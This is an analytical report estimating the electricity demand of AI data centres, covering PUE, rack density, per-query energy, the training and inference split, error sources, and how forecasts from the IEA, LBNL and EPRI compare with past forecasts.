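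Engineers deal with this by calculating the design load separately. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of power supply for American AI sites, uses the formula

design power = servers × maximum server power × near-peak PUE × contingency.

The eight-GPU server in that study averages 7.3 kW and peaks at 8.5 kW. For 10,000 of them, with a near-peak PUE of 1.4 and a contingency of 10% (both chosen here for illustration), the design power is

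10,000 × 8.5 kW × 1.4 × 1.1 = 131 MW.

The average draw, at a PUE of 1.145, is 84 MW. A training site like this would use 64% of its design power even if it ran continuously with every server installed. That is between the average connection use EPRI found at colocation sites (57%) and hyperscale sites (75%). In this example, the largest part of the gap between average draw and design power comes from the difference between average and peak PUE.

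PUE can also mislead when an operator changes the cooling. Power for fans inside a server counts as IT power, while power for the pumps in a liquid-cooling system usually counts as overhead. Replacing fans with pumps can therefore reduce a site's total power but make its PUE worse. The effect is small in a well-balanced system, where pump power is less than 3% of IT power, according to *Cognitive Infrastructure*.

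### Denser racks

A rack of ordinary servers draws 7–10 kW, while AI racks can reach 30–100 kW, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). The newest designs exceed that range. The table combines these figures with the IEA's for Nvidia's Ampere (2020), Blackwell and Rubin generations. The Hopper row assumes eight servers of 10.2 kW each.

| Rack | Power per rack | Racks for 100 MW of IT power |
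|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 7–10 kW | 10,000–14,000 |
| Ampere | 13 kW | 7,700 |
| Hopper | 82 kW | 1,200 |
| Blackwell | 130 kW | 770 |
| Rubin (announced design) | 600 kW | 170 |

From Ampere to Blackwell, rack power rose tenfold while each chip's rated power only tripled, from 400 W to 1,200 W. The rest of the increase came from packing more chips into each rack, which keeps the links between them short and fast.

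Denser racks change how a building has to deliver power and remove heat. Air can't carry away enough heat from the densest racks, so operators switch to liquid cooling, and heavy racks may need stronger floors. High current also makes wiring a problem. At about 51 volts, a common voltage inside racks, a 130 kW rack needs about 2,500 amps and a 600 kW rack nearly 12,000. At 400 volts, the 600 kW rack needs only 1,500 amps. Losses in a cable rise with the square of the current, which is one reason data centres are moving to higher-voltage direct current.

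Spare megawatts at an older site may not be usable for AI. A hall built for 10 kW racks could have 20 MW unused and still be unable to run one Blackwell rack without new cooling and wiring. In a new hall, load can grow in much larger steps, since one 600 kW rack draws as much power as 46 Ampere racks.

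## Do the estimates agree, and which errors are largest?

Most of the apparent disagreement between estimates that start from queries and estimates that start from chips comes from comparing different things. ChatGPT's prompts account for about 2% of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025, but this compares one product with a whole company. If the AI chips sold by then ran at full power all year, they would use 75% more electricity than the International Energy Agency's figures imply for AI-focused data centres, but this compares a year-end maximum with a yearly average.

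### ChatGPT's prompts and OpenAI's capacity

ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At the 0.34 Wh that Sam Altman gave for an average query, they need an average of

2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh ÷ 24 h = 35 MW,

or 0.31 TWh a year. OpenAI had 0.6 GW of capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later, so the prompts account for 6% of the first figure and 2% of the second.

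The IEA does a similar calculation for the whole world. It assumes 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches, and a generous 1 Wh per query. That comes to about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of the electricity data centres use. The IEA concludes that most planned capacity must be for other work, such as training, video, agents and business services. It adds that no company with a published per-query figure has also published a breakdown of its planned capacity.

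Some of OpenAI's gap disappears when the figures cover the same period. Capacity tripled during 2025, so the year-end figure is well above what OpenAI had when ChatGPT was handling those 2.5 billion prompts a day. For a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate, the average over the year is

(end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For OpenAI that gives (1.9 − 0.6) ÷ ln(1.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1.13 GW.

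Capacity is also a maximum, and average power draw is lower. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres had 114 GW of installed capacity in 2025 and drew 48% of that on average. The table applies the same percentage to OpenAI and uses Epoch AI's estimate that about half of the company's computing in 2025 went to inference.

| Step | Power |
|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2025 | 1,900 MW |
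| Average capacity during 2025 | 1,130 MW |
| Half of that, for inference | 560 MW |
| Average draw at 48% of capacity | 270 MW |
| ChatGPT prompts at 0.34 Wh | 35 MW |

The gap between the estimates has shrunk from a factor of 54 to less than 8. A draw of 270 MW spread over 2.5 billion prompts a day is 2.6 Wh per prompt. If inference servers average only 32% of their rating, as the utilisation figures from Smith and colleagues suggest, the draw is 180 MW and the energy is 1.7 Wh per prompt. This matches the average Oviedo and colleagues calculated for a service where one query in ten is a long reasoning query. A moderate share of heavy queries could therefore close the gap without any agents or video, but only if Altman's "average" meant a typical query. If it was a true mean, the 35 MW already includes the heavy queries.

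### What uses the rest?

Agents could account for the remaining gap even if people used them far less than chat. The difference between 270 MW and 35 MW amounts to 5.6 GWh a day. At 100 Wh per instruction, which is within the range that Hausfather's records suggest for a coding agent, 5.6 GWh would power 56 million instructions a day, or one for every 45 chat prompts. OpenAI doesn't publish how many instructions its agents receive. Coding agents were much less common in mid-2025 than they are now, so they probably explain only part of the gap for that year and more of it for 2026.

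Images are a less likely explanation. At 3 Wh each, it would take 1.9 billion images a day to use 5.6 GWh, almost as many as there were prompts. Video is more plausible, since 56 million clips a day at 100 Wh each would use the same amount, but the energy per clip is very uncertain and there is no public count of clips either.

Business use explains less than one might expect, because much of it is outside OpenAI's 1.9 GW. Customers who buy directly from OpenAI do use that capacity, but Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and OpenAI's figure presumably excludes the capacity that Azure uses to run them. Epoch AI estimates that including it would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, or 50% at most.

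Recommender systems matter a good deal to the IEA's worldwide sum. These models choose posts, videos and advertisements, and most of their users never type a prompt. According to outside estimates, Meta divided its AI chips about evenly between recommenders and frontier AI in mid-2025. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. If half of them served recommenders and a fifth were not yet running, the recommenders had roughly 1 GW of IT capacity, assuming the same mix of chips as OpenAI's. At 48% of capacity they would use about 4 TWh a year, slightly more than the IEA's 10 billion queries a day would use. The true figure may be lower, because Meta moved towards frontier AI late in 2025.

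Google's computing is harder to divide. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that pay for Gemini. The other half covers Google DeepMind and internal uses such as recommender systems.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their chips, with idle chips as a separate category. These are spares that stay switched on in case a machine fails, machines that are down, and new racks that haven't started work. A company that triples its capacity every year will always have a lot of new racks. The disclosures would replace much of the guesswork above, though a planner would still have to convert them from chip-hours to megawatts.

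### How much goes to training?

Published figures for the split between training and inference appear to conflict. The IEA says the balance "has already shifted decisively from training to inference", but Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing attributes most of its computing costs to research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's computing bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of the year and that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

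| Who | Period | Training or research | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI servers (Smith and colleagues) | 2024 | About 35% | Power used for training |
| OpenAI (Epoch AI) | 2025 | About half | Computing used for research |
| Anthropic (Downing) | First half of 2026 | More than half | Spending on research and development |

The figures cover different groups. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power used about 38% of the world's running AI chips. If they spent half of that on research, their research used 19% of the world total. The remaining chips would need to spend only a quarter of their time on training for the worldwide share to reach about 35%, the figure Smith and colleagues give for American servers a year earlier. A leading developer can therefore spend most of its computing on research while most of the world's AI chips do inference.

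"Research" also covers far more than training runs. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than 25% of research spending on computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments and abandoned models use much of the rest. Some research is technically inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many attempts at a problem, and training then strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Dean and Larsen count those attempts as internal inference, along with tests of new models and the coding agents that a company's own staff use. For a power planner, internal inference is closer to training, because it doesn't have to follow customers' waking hours.

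In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people often overestimate the computing used to train the company's models, according to the Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The largest models may have used more, because McCandlish's statement covers only most of the models.

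A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 47 million hours of H100 time, assuming the chips achieve 30% of their rated 8-bit speed. At 1,450 W of IT power per chip, the run would use 68 GWh. On Blackwell chips it would use about 39 GWh. A rival estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, which would use about 5.9 TWh a year at 48% of capacity. One such training run would use around 1% of that.

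Estimating training energy by adding up known models therefore introduces two errors. The estimate for each model is probably too high, at least for Anthropic, and the list leaves out most of the research. Estimates based on installed hardware avoid both problems. McCandlish's statement changes the likely split of Anthropic's electricity use but not the estimated total.

Training's share of spending or chips can differ from its share of electricity, because training and inference servers draw different fractions of their rated power. With the utilisation that Smith and colleagues project for 2030, a training server would average 68% of its rating and an inference server 32%. If a company split its servers equally between the two, training would use 68% of the electricity. If idle servers draw half their rating, that share falls to 57%.

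The split can also go out of date within months. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic has started to publish measures of how it allocates its computing, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

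### Chips sold and electricity used

The other comparison starts from hardware. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Running all year, they would use

30 GW × 8,760 h = 263 TWh.

The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 TWh in 2030, a little more than three times their 2025 use, which implies about 150 TWh for 2025. The 263 TWh figure is clearly too high as an estimate of consumption, since it would be 54% of the electricity that all data centres used that year.

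Four corrections apply to the 263 TWh.

The 30 GW is a year-end figure. Computing power tripled during the year, but rated power grew more slowly because newer chips need fewer watts for the same speed. If rated power grew 2.4-fold, from 12.5 GW to 30 GW, it averaged 20 GW over the year.

**Installation.** A delay of one quarter between sale and use reduces the running total by a fifth.

**Actual draw.** The table assumes 60% of the rating, roughly midway between a lightly used inference server (32%) and a busy one (80%).

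**Cooling.** For annual energy, an average PUE of 1.2 is more realistic for large AI sites than Epoch AI's peak value of 1.4.

| Step | Multiply by | Average power | Energy in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold, at full rating | – | 30 GW | 263 TWh |
| Average stock during the year | 0.67 | 20 GW | 175 TWh |
| One-quarter installation delay | 0.80 | 16 GW | 141 TWh |
| Draw of 60% of rating | 0.60 | 9.6 GW | 84 TWh |
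| Average PUE of 1.2 | 0.86 | 8.3 GW | 72 TWh |

The first two corrections alone bring the chip estimate below the IEA's 150 TWh, and all four bring it to about half that figure. The raw numbers were closer because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled.

A two-quarter delay would lower the result to 58 TWh, and a draw of 80% would raise it to 97 TWh. Even the higher figure is well below 150 TWh, so the rest of the gap probably has another cause.

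The number of chips is unlikely to be that cause. The IT capacity of the world's data centres rose from 68 GW to 82 GW in 2025, a net increase of 14 GW, according to the IEA. The chips Epoch AI counts, together with their servers and networks, would add about 10 GW, assuming a one-quarter delay. That leaves about 4 GW for growth in ordinary servers and storage, which is plausible.

### What counts as AI

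Much of the remaining difference probably comes from definitions. The IEA defines AI-focused data centres as sites with large numbers of servers that contain accelerators, and it counts everything on those sites, including storage and ordinary servers. The chip estimate includes only accelerators and their supporting equipment.

Three figures for 2024 show how much the definition matters.

| What the figure covers | Electricity in 2024 |
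|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres (IEA) | About 100 TWh |
| AI work on servers with accelerators (IEA, cited by Koomey and Masanet) | About 62 TWh |
| Sites with public evidence of AI use (Xie and colleagues) | 57 TWh |

The first row follows from the IEA's statement that consumption at these sites grew by 50% in 2025. The second comes from *Understanding AI Energy Use*, in which Koomey and Masanet cite the IEA's earlier estimate that AI work on such servers took about 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024. If that work also grew by 50%, it used about 94 TWh in 2025. The corrected chip estimate of 72 TWh is then too low by a factor of 1.3, which is well within its uncertainty. Koomey and Masanet don't say whether the 15% includes cooling. If it doesn't, the factor is closer to 1.6.

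Xie and colleagues reach the lowest total, 57 TWh, using a different method. They examined public evidence on 9,946 data centres for signs of AI work, such as dense racks and liquid cooling. They count sites with clear evidence in full and borderline sites in part. Sites without enough evidence stay "unresolved" and add nothing to the total, even though some surely run AI, so the total is more likely to be too low than too high.

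The published range for 2024 is 54.8 to 59.1 TWh, about 4% either side of the midpoint. It reflects uncertainty in load factors, PUE, start dates and similar inputs, but not in which sites count as AI. The IEA uses a broader definition, and its total is about 75% higher. A narrow range can therefore leave out the largest source of uncertainty, and a reader who saw only this one would think the 2024 figure nearly settled.

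The definition doesn't change the load a grid operator has to plan for, because a substation has to supply the storage and ordinary servers too. But it matters to anyone who combines sources. Applying the IEA's growth rate for AI-focused sites to Xie and colleagues' total, for example, gives a figure far below the IEA's.

### How errors combine

Most of these estimates multiply several uncertain numbers together. Suppose one input could be off by a factor of 1.3 in either direction, another by 1.5 and a third by 2. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel, and the combined factor is

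exp(√((ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)²)) = 2.3.

If all three errors lean the same way, they multiply:

1.3 × 1.5 × 2 = 3.9.

For a central estimate of 100 TWh, the range is 43 to 233 TWh if the errors are independent and 26 to 390 TWh in the worst case.

If the errors are independent, the largest one accounts for most of the combined error. Eliminating the factor of 1.3 would only reduce the combined factor from 2.3 to 2.2, while eliminating the factor of 2 would reduce it to 1.6. An analyst who is unsure how much power servers draw on average would therefore gain little from counting the chips more accurately.

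The errors are often not independent. All four corrections to the 263 TWh figure lowered it, because each replaced a maximum with a more typical value. An estimate built from ratings, year-end totals and peak PUE uses a high value for every input, and the errors multiply.

The IEA estimates that American data centres used 183 TWh in 2024, within 5% of the 192 TWh estimated by Smith and colleagues. The two estimates share assumptions, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. The IEA follows a method developed at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which produced the Smith estimate. It also takes server lifetimes, idle power and utilisation from the laboratory's previous report and applies them worldwide. If AI servers draw half their rated power when idle, both totals could be too low. The comparison between chips and consumption is a better test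 because more of its inputs come from separate sources, although both sides depend on sales data.

Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its estimates of a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If its 99 sites were equal in size and the errors independent, most of the errors would cancel, and the total would probably be correct to within about 4%. But a few sites are much larger than the rest, and a mistaken assumption about cooling equipment would affect many sites at once, so the total is less certain than that. This averaging does not help an engineer responsible for one substation, who has to plan for the full factor of 1.4.

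### The largest errors

The table ranks the main errors roughly by size. A factor of 3 in the "too low" direction means the true value is three times the estimate.

| Error | Size | Direction | Effect on annual energy | Effect on local peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a test without batching to a large service | 4–20 times | Too high | Large | Large if the estimate starts from queries |
| Multiplying a median query by the number of requests | 3–15 times | Too low | Large | Large if the estimate starts from queries |
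| Counting only chat prompts (OpenAI's inference, 2025) | 5–8 times | Too low | Large | Large if the estimate starts from queries |
| Using rated power for average draw | 1.3–3 times | Too high | Large | Small, as peaks come much closer to the rating |
| Choosing a different definition of AI | 1.6–1.8 times | Either | Large for AI totals | None |
| Using year-end stock for the yearly average | 1.4–1.6 times | Too high | Moderate | None |
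| Ignoring installation delays | 1.2–1.6 times | Too high | Moderate | Small for a site due in several years |
| Estimating one site from satellite images | 1.4 times | Either | Small in a national total | Large |
| Confusing average and peak PUE | 1.2 times | Either | Small | Moderate |
| Miscounting Nvidia's chip sales | About 1.1 times | Either | Small | None |

The three largest errors are all in estimates based on query data. Errors in hardware estimates are mostly below a factor of two, so hardware is the better basis for estimating total demand. Query data are still useful for explaining why demand is growing, for example whether agents are replacing chat.

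Different errors also matter for estimates of annual energy and local peak demand. Because the stock of chips grows during the year, the year-end stock is a poor basis for estimating annual energy, though it is the right basis for estimating the peak at the end of that year. Average power draw has a much larger effect on annual energy than on the peak. Local peak demand also depends on which substation will supply the chips, and a worldwide count doesn't include that information.

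A site whose servers have a combined rating of 100 MW would use between 0.32 and 0.68 TWh a year if the servers averaged between 32% and 68% of that rating and the PUE averaged 1.145. That range is more than two to one. At the busiest hour, an inference site might reach 80% of its rating and a large training site 97%. With a PUE at the peak of between 1.2 and 1.4, demand would be 96 to 136 MW, a range of only 1.4 to one. An engineer who knows what equipment a site will contain can therefore estimate its peak more accurately than its annual energy use. Before construction, however, the equipment is usually the larger unknown. If the operator fills only half the hall by the planned date, the peak will be about half as high, which an engineer could not predict from measurements of a single server.

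## How is future electricity demand forecast, and how good have forecasts been?

Forecasters agree to within about 10% on how much electricity American data centres used in 2024, but their forecasts for 2030 range from 383 to 843 TWh. Some forecasters start from shipments of chips and servers, and others from announced building projects. They also differ on how much shortages of memory chips and grid power will slow construction.

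### Forecasts based on shipments

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) has the most detailed model of American data centres. For a forecast, its researchers extend their count of installed equipment with the shipments that market analysts expect:

units in use = last year's units + new shipments − units reaching the end of their life

Converting this count to energy gives the electricity the equipment would use if suppliers delivered all of it and the grid could power it. Smith and colleagues say they don't model grid power shortages, regulatory changes or technical breakthroughs.

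LBNL's December 2024 report estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023 and would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. It gave no central forecast, and it produced the range by setting every uncertain input to its highest or lowest value at once. The June 2026 update made substantial changes.

| | 2024 report | 2025 Update (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest historical year | 176 TWh in 2023 | 192 TWh in 2024 |
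| Forecast for 2028 | 325–580 TWh | 464 TWh |
| Forecast for 2030 | None | 649 TWh (521–843) |
| Accelerators counted | GPUs only | GPUs and custom chips such as TPUs |
| Utilisation of inference servers | 40% | 20% by 2030 |
| Life of an AI server | Same as an ordinary server (5.7 years from 2023) | 5 years |

The new figure for 2028 is close to the middle of the old range, but only because large changes in the inputs offset each other. Adding custom chips raised the total, and lower utilisation reduced it. Between editions, the market-research firm IDC also cut its forecast of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half while raising its revenue forecast, because buyers are moving to fewer and more powerful chips. IDC now forecasts high-end chips by the amount of silicon they contain, in units of Nvidia's B300. This makes sense for a power forecast because a chip's power draw grows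 roughly with its area, and silicon supply currently limits production.

Smith and colleagues also tested their inputs one at a time. Cutting expected accelerator shipments by 15% lowers the 2030 total to 578 TWh, and shortening an AI server's life from five years to four lowers it to 590 TWh. Raising shipments of custom chips by 15% adds only 15 TWh. Raising both the idle power and the utilisation of inference servers from 20% to 30% has the largest effect, increasing the total to 782 TWh. Reaching either end of the full range, 521 to 843 TWh, would require every input to be wrong in the same direction, which they consider unlikely.

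The model assumes that all custom chips are in the United States because IDC's data don't show where they end up. This probably makes the central figure too high, since Google, for example, rents out TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

### The IEA's world forecast

The IEA applies LBNL's approach worldwide and uses market data to divide the equipment among regions. In its central forecast, the Base Case, data centres' electricity consumption rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to 945 TWh in 2030. AI-focused sites account for about 465 TWh of the 2030 total. Ordinary computing contributes about a third of the growth.

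The main input is annual accelerator shipments, which the IEA expects to be 2.2 times as high in 2030 as in 2025. By then manufacturers would ship about 20 GW of accelerated servers a year, excluding cooling and ordinary servers. Consumption would grow an average of 14% a year, compared with 17% in 2025. If it kept growing at 17%, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030.

The IEA expects slower growth mostly because of bottlenecks. In 2025, chipmakers lacked enough capacity for advanced packaging, the last step in making a high-end chip. Since then the tightest limit has been high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor. A leading GPU system had less than 150 GB of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 GB by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024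 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to start operating, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can supply at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The IEA calls this broadly in line with the additions in its Base Case. The limit is somewhat looser than it sounds, though. If 25 GW of servers averaged 49% of their capacity, the IEA's figure for all IT equipment in 2025, and had a PUE of 1.2, they would use

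25 GW × 0.49 × 1.2 × 8,760 h = 129 TWh a year.

The Base Case adds an average of 92 TWh a year, including ordinary servers. Retiring old machines would close part of the gap, but memory supply alone doesn't seem to rule out somewhat faster growth than the Base Case.

Financing could also limit data-centre growth. The IEA estimates that its Base Case requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, or $780 billion a year. Large technology and cloud companies had already announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres. To meet the forecast, spending would have to stay near its 2026 level for five years but would not have to keep rising. Sustaining that level would depend on lenders and shareholders, because spending in 2026 will absorb almost all the cash these companies generate.

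The IEA publishes three other cases, and describes its figures for 2035 as exploratory.

| Case | Main assumption | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Stronger AI adoption, and bottlenecks ease | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| Base | Current trends and bottlenecks | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, with smaller and more efficient models | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment and local delays | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

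The forecast range for 2030 has narrowed sharply. In the IEA's April 2025 report, consumption in the Lift-Off Case tripled to roughly 1,250 TWh by 2030. The IEA now considers such rapid growth unlikely before 2030 because of the bottlenecks, but more plausible afterwards.

The IEA's new range is probably too narrow. It spans 175 TWh for the whole world, while LBNL's spans 322 TWh for the United States alone. The IEA varies adoption, efficiency and bottlenecks across its cases. If idle power turned out higher than it assumes, consumption could exceed the Lift-Off figure even with no more chips.

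The IEA's newest forecast, published in November in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, is slightly higher. It puts consumption at about 1,000 TWh by the end of the decade, according to Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

### Forecasts based on announced projects

EPRI bases its forecast on data for each state about data centres that are operating, under construction or planned. It assumes that a share of the unfinished ones will be running by 2030, and EPRI (2026) gives the share used in each of its three scenarios.

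| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The Low scenario comes to 383 TWh and the High scenario to 793 TWh. Both figures depend on completion rates that EPRI assumed and on how quickly new sites fill up.

Forecasts based on project lists show where demand may appear, which shipment data can't do. EPRI expects data centres to take 41 to 59% of Virginia's electricity by 2030, up from more than 25% now, and more than 20% in up to seven other states. But project lists, like lists of connection requests, include sites that will never open. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, describes EPRI's figures as closer to a record of developers' claims on future power than a direct forecast.

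Project lists also change quickly. EPRI's new range is about 60% higher than the one it published in 2024, mainly because developers announced or started so many sites in the following 18 months. The 2024 study's highest scenario, which Energy Central reported as 403 TWh in 2030, is now only just above EPRI's new Low scenario.

Slides from EPRI (2026) give the 2030 range as 45 to 94 GW. These figures are close to average power draw, since the High scenario's 793 TWh spread over a year is 91 GW. LBNL's 148 GW for the same year is the capacity of grid connections. LBNL's forecast therefore looks far higher than EPRI's High scenario when both are in gigawatts, although the electricity consumption it predicts is 18% lower.

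### Comparing the American forecasts

| Forecast | Starting point | 2024 | 2030 | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA Base Case | World shipments, with bottlenecks | 183 TWh | 426 TWh | 2.3-fold |
| LBNL | Shipments to the US | 192 TWh | 649 TWh (521–843) | 3.4-fold |
| EPRI | Building projects | 177–192 TWh | 383–793 TWh | 2.1- to 4.3-fold |

The IEA and LBNL use nearly the same method, but LBNL's forecast for American data centres in 2030 is 52% higher, and the two are hard to reconcile. If American data centres used LBNL's 649 TWh and the world total were the IEA's 945 TWh, the rest of the world would use 296 TWh, barely more than the 261 TWh it used in 2025. If the IEA kept its forecast for other countries but adopted LBNL's figure for the United States, its world total would be 1,168 TWh, well above the Lift-Off Case.

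Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different forecasts of shipments. Their treatment of custom chips and the IEA's allowance for bottlenecks probably contribute too. The memory limit doesn't rule out LBNL's forecast, because 129 TWh a year worldwide is more than the roughly 80 TWh that the forecast adds each year in the United States between 2026 and 2028.

National electricity demand provides a rough check on LBNL's forecast. The IEA's mid-2026 update, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, forecasts that American demand will grow by close to 2% in 2026, or roughly 80 TWh. LBNL projects that data-centre demand alone will grow by 29% that year, or about 68 TWh. That would leave only about 12 TWh of growth for everything else, including air conditioning and industry, which the IEA names as important causes of the growth. The IEA's average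 growth rate for American data centres, 14% a year, would add about 31 TWh. So LBNL's figure for 2026 looks too high, perhaps because chips take longer to install than its model assumes. In that case, some of the growth would come later.

The IEA's forecast of 426 TWh may be too low. The IEA estimates that American data centres' consumption grew by 22% in 2025, but its forecast implies average growth of 14% a year over the next five years, which would require an abrupt slowdown. Mytton expects 400 to 600 TWh around the end of the decade. That range seems reasonable given the evidence, though planners should allow for more.

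Percentages of national electricity are a poor way to compare these forecasts because they are based on different national totals. LBNL's 649 TWh is 11.8% of American electricity in 2030, based on a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. That forecast implies total demand of about 5,500 TWh, while EPRI's percentages imply only 4,300 to 4,700 TWh. Measured against EPRI's totals, 649 TWh would be 14 to 15%, which is above the 13% in EPRI's Medium scenario.

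### Will efficiency make demand level off?

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by a factor of ten or more each year, according to the IEA, and Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in twelve months. Better chips account for only a small part of this. Leading accelerators have improved their performance per watt by 30 to 40% a year over the past decade, and the gains are slowing. At 35% a year, hardware improvement would account for a factor of 1.35 of Google's drop, leaving a factor of about 24 for smaller models, better software and fuller servers. Some of those savings, such as filling batches, can only be made once.

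Total consumption has kept rising because use has grown and tasks have become heavier. According to the IEA, the main model providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold within a year. Agents use far more energy than chat, and they can keep working while nobody is waiting, so computing is less tied to human attention.

Greater efficiency may cause some of this growth by making AI cheaper to use. Economists call this the rebound effect. When the extra use outweighs the energy saved, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who described it for coal.

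A simple model shows where the boundary lies. Suppose the price of a task falls in step with its energy use, and people respond to a 1% price cut by running about ε% more tasks. Then

total energy ∝ (energy per task)^(1 − ε).

If ε is 0.5, halving the energy per task cuts total consumption by 29%. If ε is 1, total consumption stays the same. If ε is 1.5, it rises by 41%.

Nobody has good data on ε for AI. Revenue is weak evidence. If revenue rises while prices per task fall, use must have grown by more than prices fell, as it would with ε above 1. But the models also improved, and many customers would have used them more even at the old price, so fivefold revenue growth does not show how much of the growth in use came from lower prices.

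Mytton takes a middle position. He is sceptical of the highest forecasts because companies have a strong financial incentive to save energy, and he expects those savings to appear eventually. But he accepts that cheaper inference could increase total consumption if demand responds strongly to price.

Software and hardware efficiency affect a power forecast differently. Software that halves the energy per task frees half of a chip's time, but if the operator fills that time with other work, the site uses as much electricity as before. Software gains therefore lower electricity demand mostly by reducing future chip orders. A more efficient chip does more work per watt, but a buyer with a fixed amount of grid power will usually install as many chips as the connection allows.

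AI's electricity demand would level off if the world's computing capacity grew no faster than performance per watt, which improves by 30 to 40% a year. Epoch AI estimates that rated capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, even if efficiency improved by 35% a year, the combined power rating of the world's AI chips would nearly double every year. For demand to level off, growth in computing would have to slow dramatically, either because people ran out of useful work for the chips or because companies ran out of money, memory or power.

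Even then, demand would take years to flatten. If accelerator shipments rose evenly to 2.2 times their 2025 level by 2030 and then stopped growing, each chip lasted five years, and power per chip stayed the same, the number of chips in use would still grow by more than a quarter between 2030 and 2034. This is because the chips retired each year would come from earlier, smaller shipments.

Tom Wilson of EPRI told E&E News (*Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*) that a much more efficient server would not have much effect on power demand through 2028 unless manufacturers scaled it up very rapidly.

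Demand does not level off before 2030 in any of the IEA's cases. In the High Efficiency Case, consumption still grows by 79% between 2025 and 2030, then by about 3% a year until 2035. Growth after 2030 is slowest in the Headwinds Case, at 2.5% a year, because of weaker demand and investment.

### How past forecasts turned out

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that computers and the internet would need half of it within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at LBNL found the 8% figure about eight times too high. Much of the error came from assuming that computers and network equipment drew far more power than measurements showed. LBNL later estimated that all office and network equipment used no more than about 3% of the country's electricity, and demand never came close to the half that Huber and Mills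 had forecast.

A more careful forecast, which the US Environmental Protection Agency gave Congress in 2007, was also too high. It said that US data centres had used about 61 TWh in 2006 and, on current trends, would use more than 100 TWh by 2011. The estimates Smith and colleagues collected put their use at only 60 to 80 TWh around 2017. *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that the computing output of data centres worldwide rose by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%.

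Forecasters who extended the earlier trend missed several efficiency gains. Companies closed inefficient server rooms and moved their work to hyperscale sites. They also used virtualisation, which lets one machine do the work of several, and operators improved cooling. Anyone who expects AI demand to level off can point to this decade as a precedent.

Past efficiency gains are a limited precedent for AI. Mytton points out that the leading AI companies already run their models in efficient hyperscale sites, so they can't repeat the savings from moving out of old server rooms. Better cooling can't save much more either. At American AI sites, even a perfect PUE of 1.0 would cut electricity use by only 13%, less than a year's growth at current rates. Further savings would have to come from chips, models and better use of servers.

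Many of the old estimates were poor. In 2022 Mytton reviewed 258 estimates of data-centre energy use from 46 publications dated 2007 to 2021, and considered only two sources reliable, LBNL and Borderstep, a German research institute. Today's estimates of past consumption agree with each other much more closely, though they are not fully independent.

In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, published by the think tank RAND, Pilz, Mahmood and Heim (2025) extrapolated the growth in chip supply. They calculated that AI data centres would need 68 GW of capacity by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030 if that growth stayed exponential. The 2027 figure looks plausible. Dividing the 20.4 GW of facility power in Epoch AI's database by its estimated coverage of 46% gives a world total of about 44 GW in late 2026. Adding 25 GW of servers in 2027, with a PUE of 1.2, would bring the total to 74 GW.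 This check is rough because the database's coverage is so uncertain.

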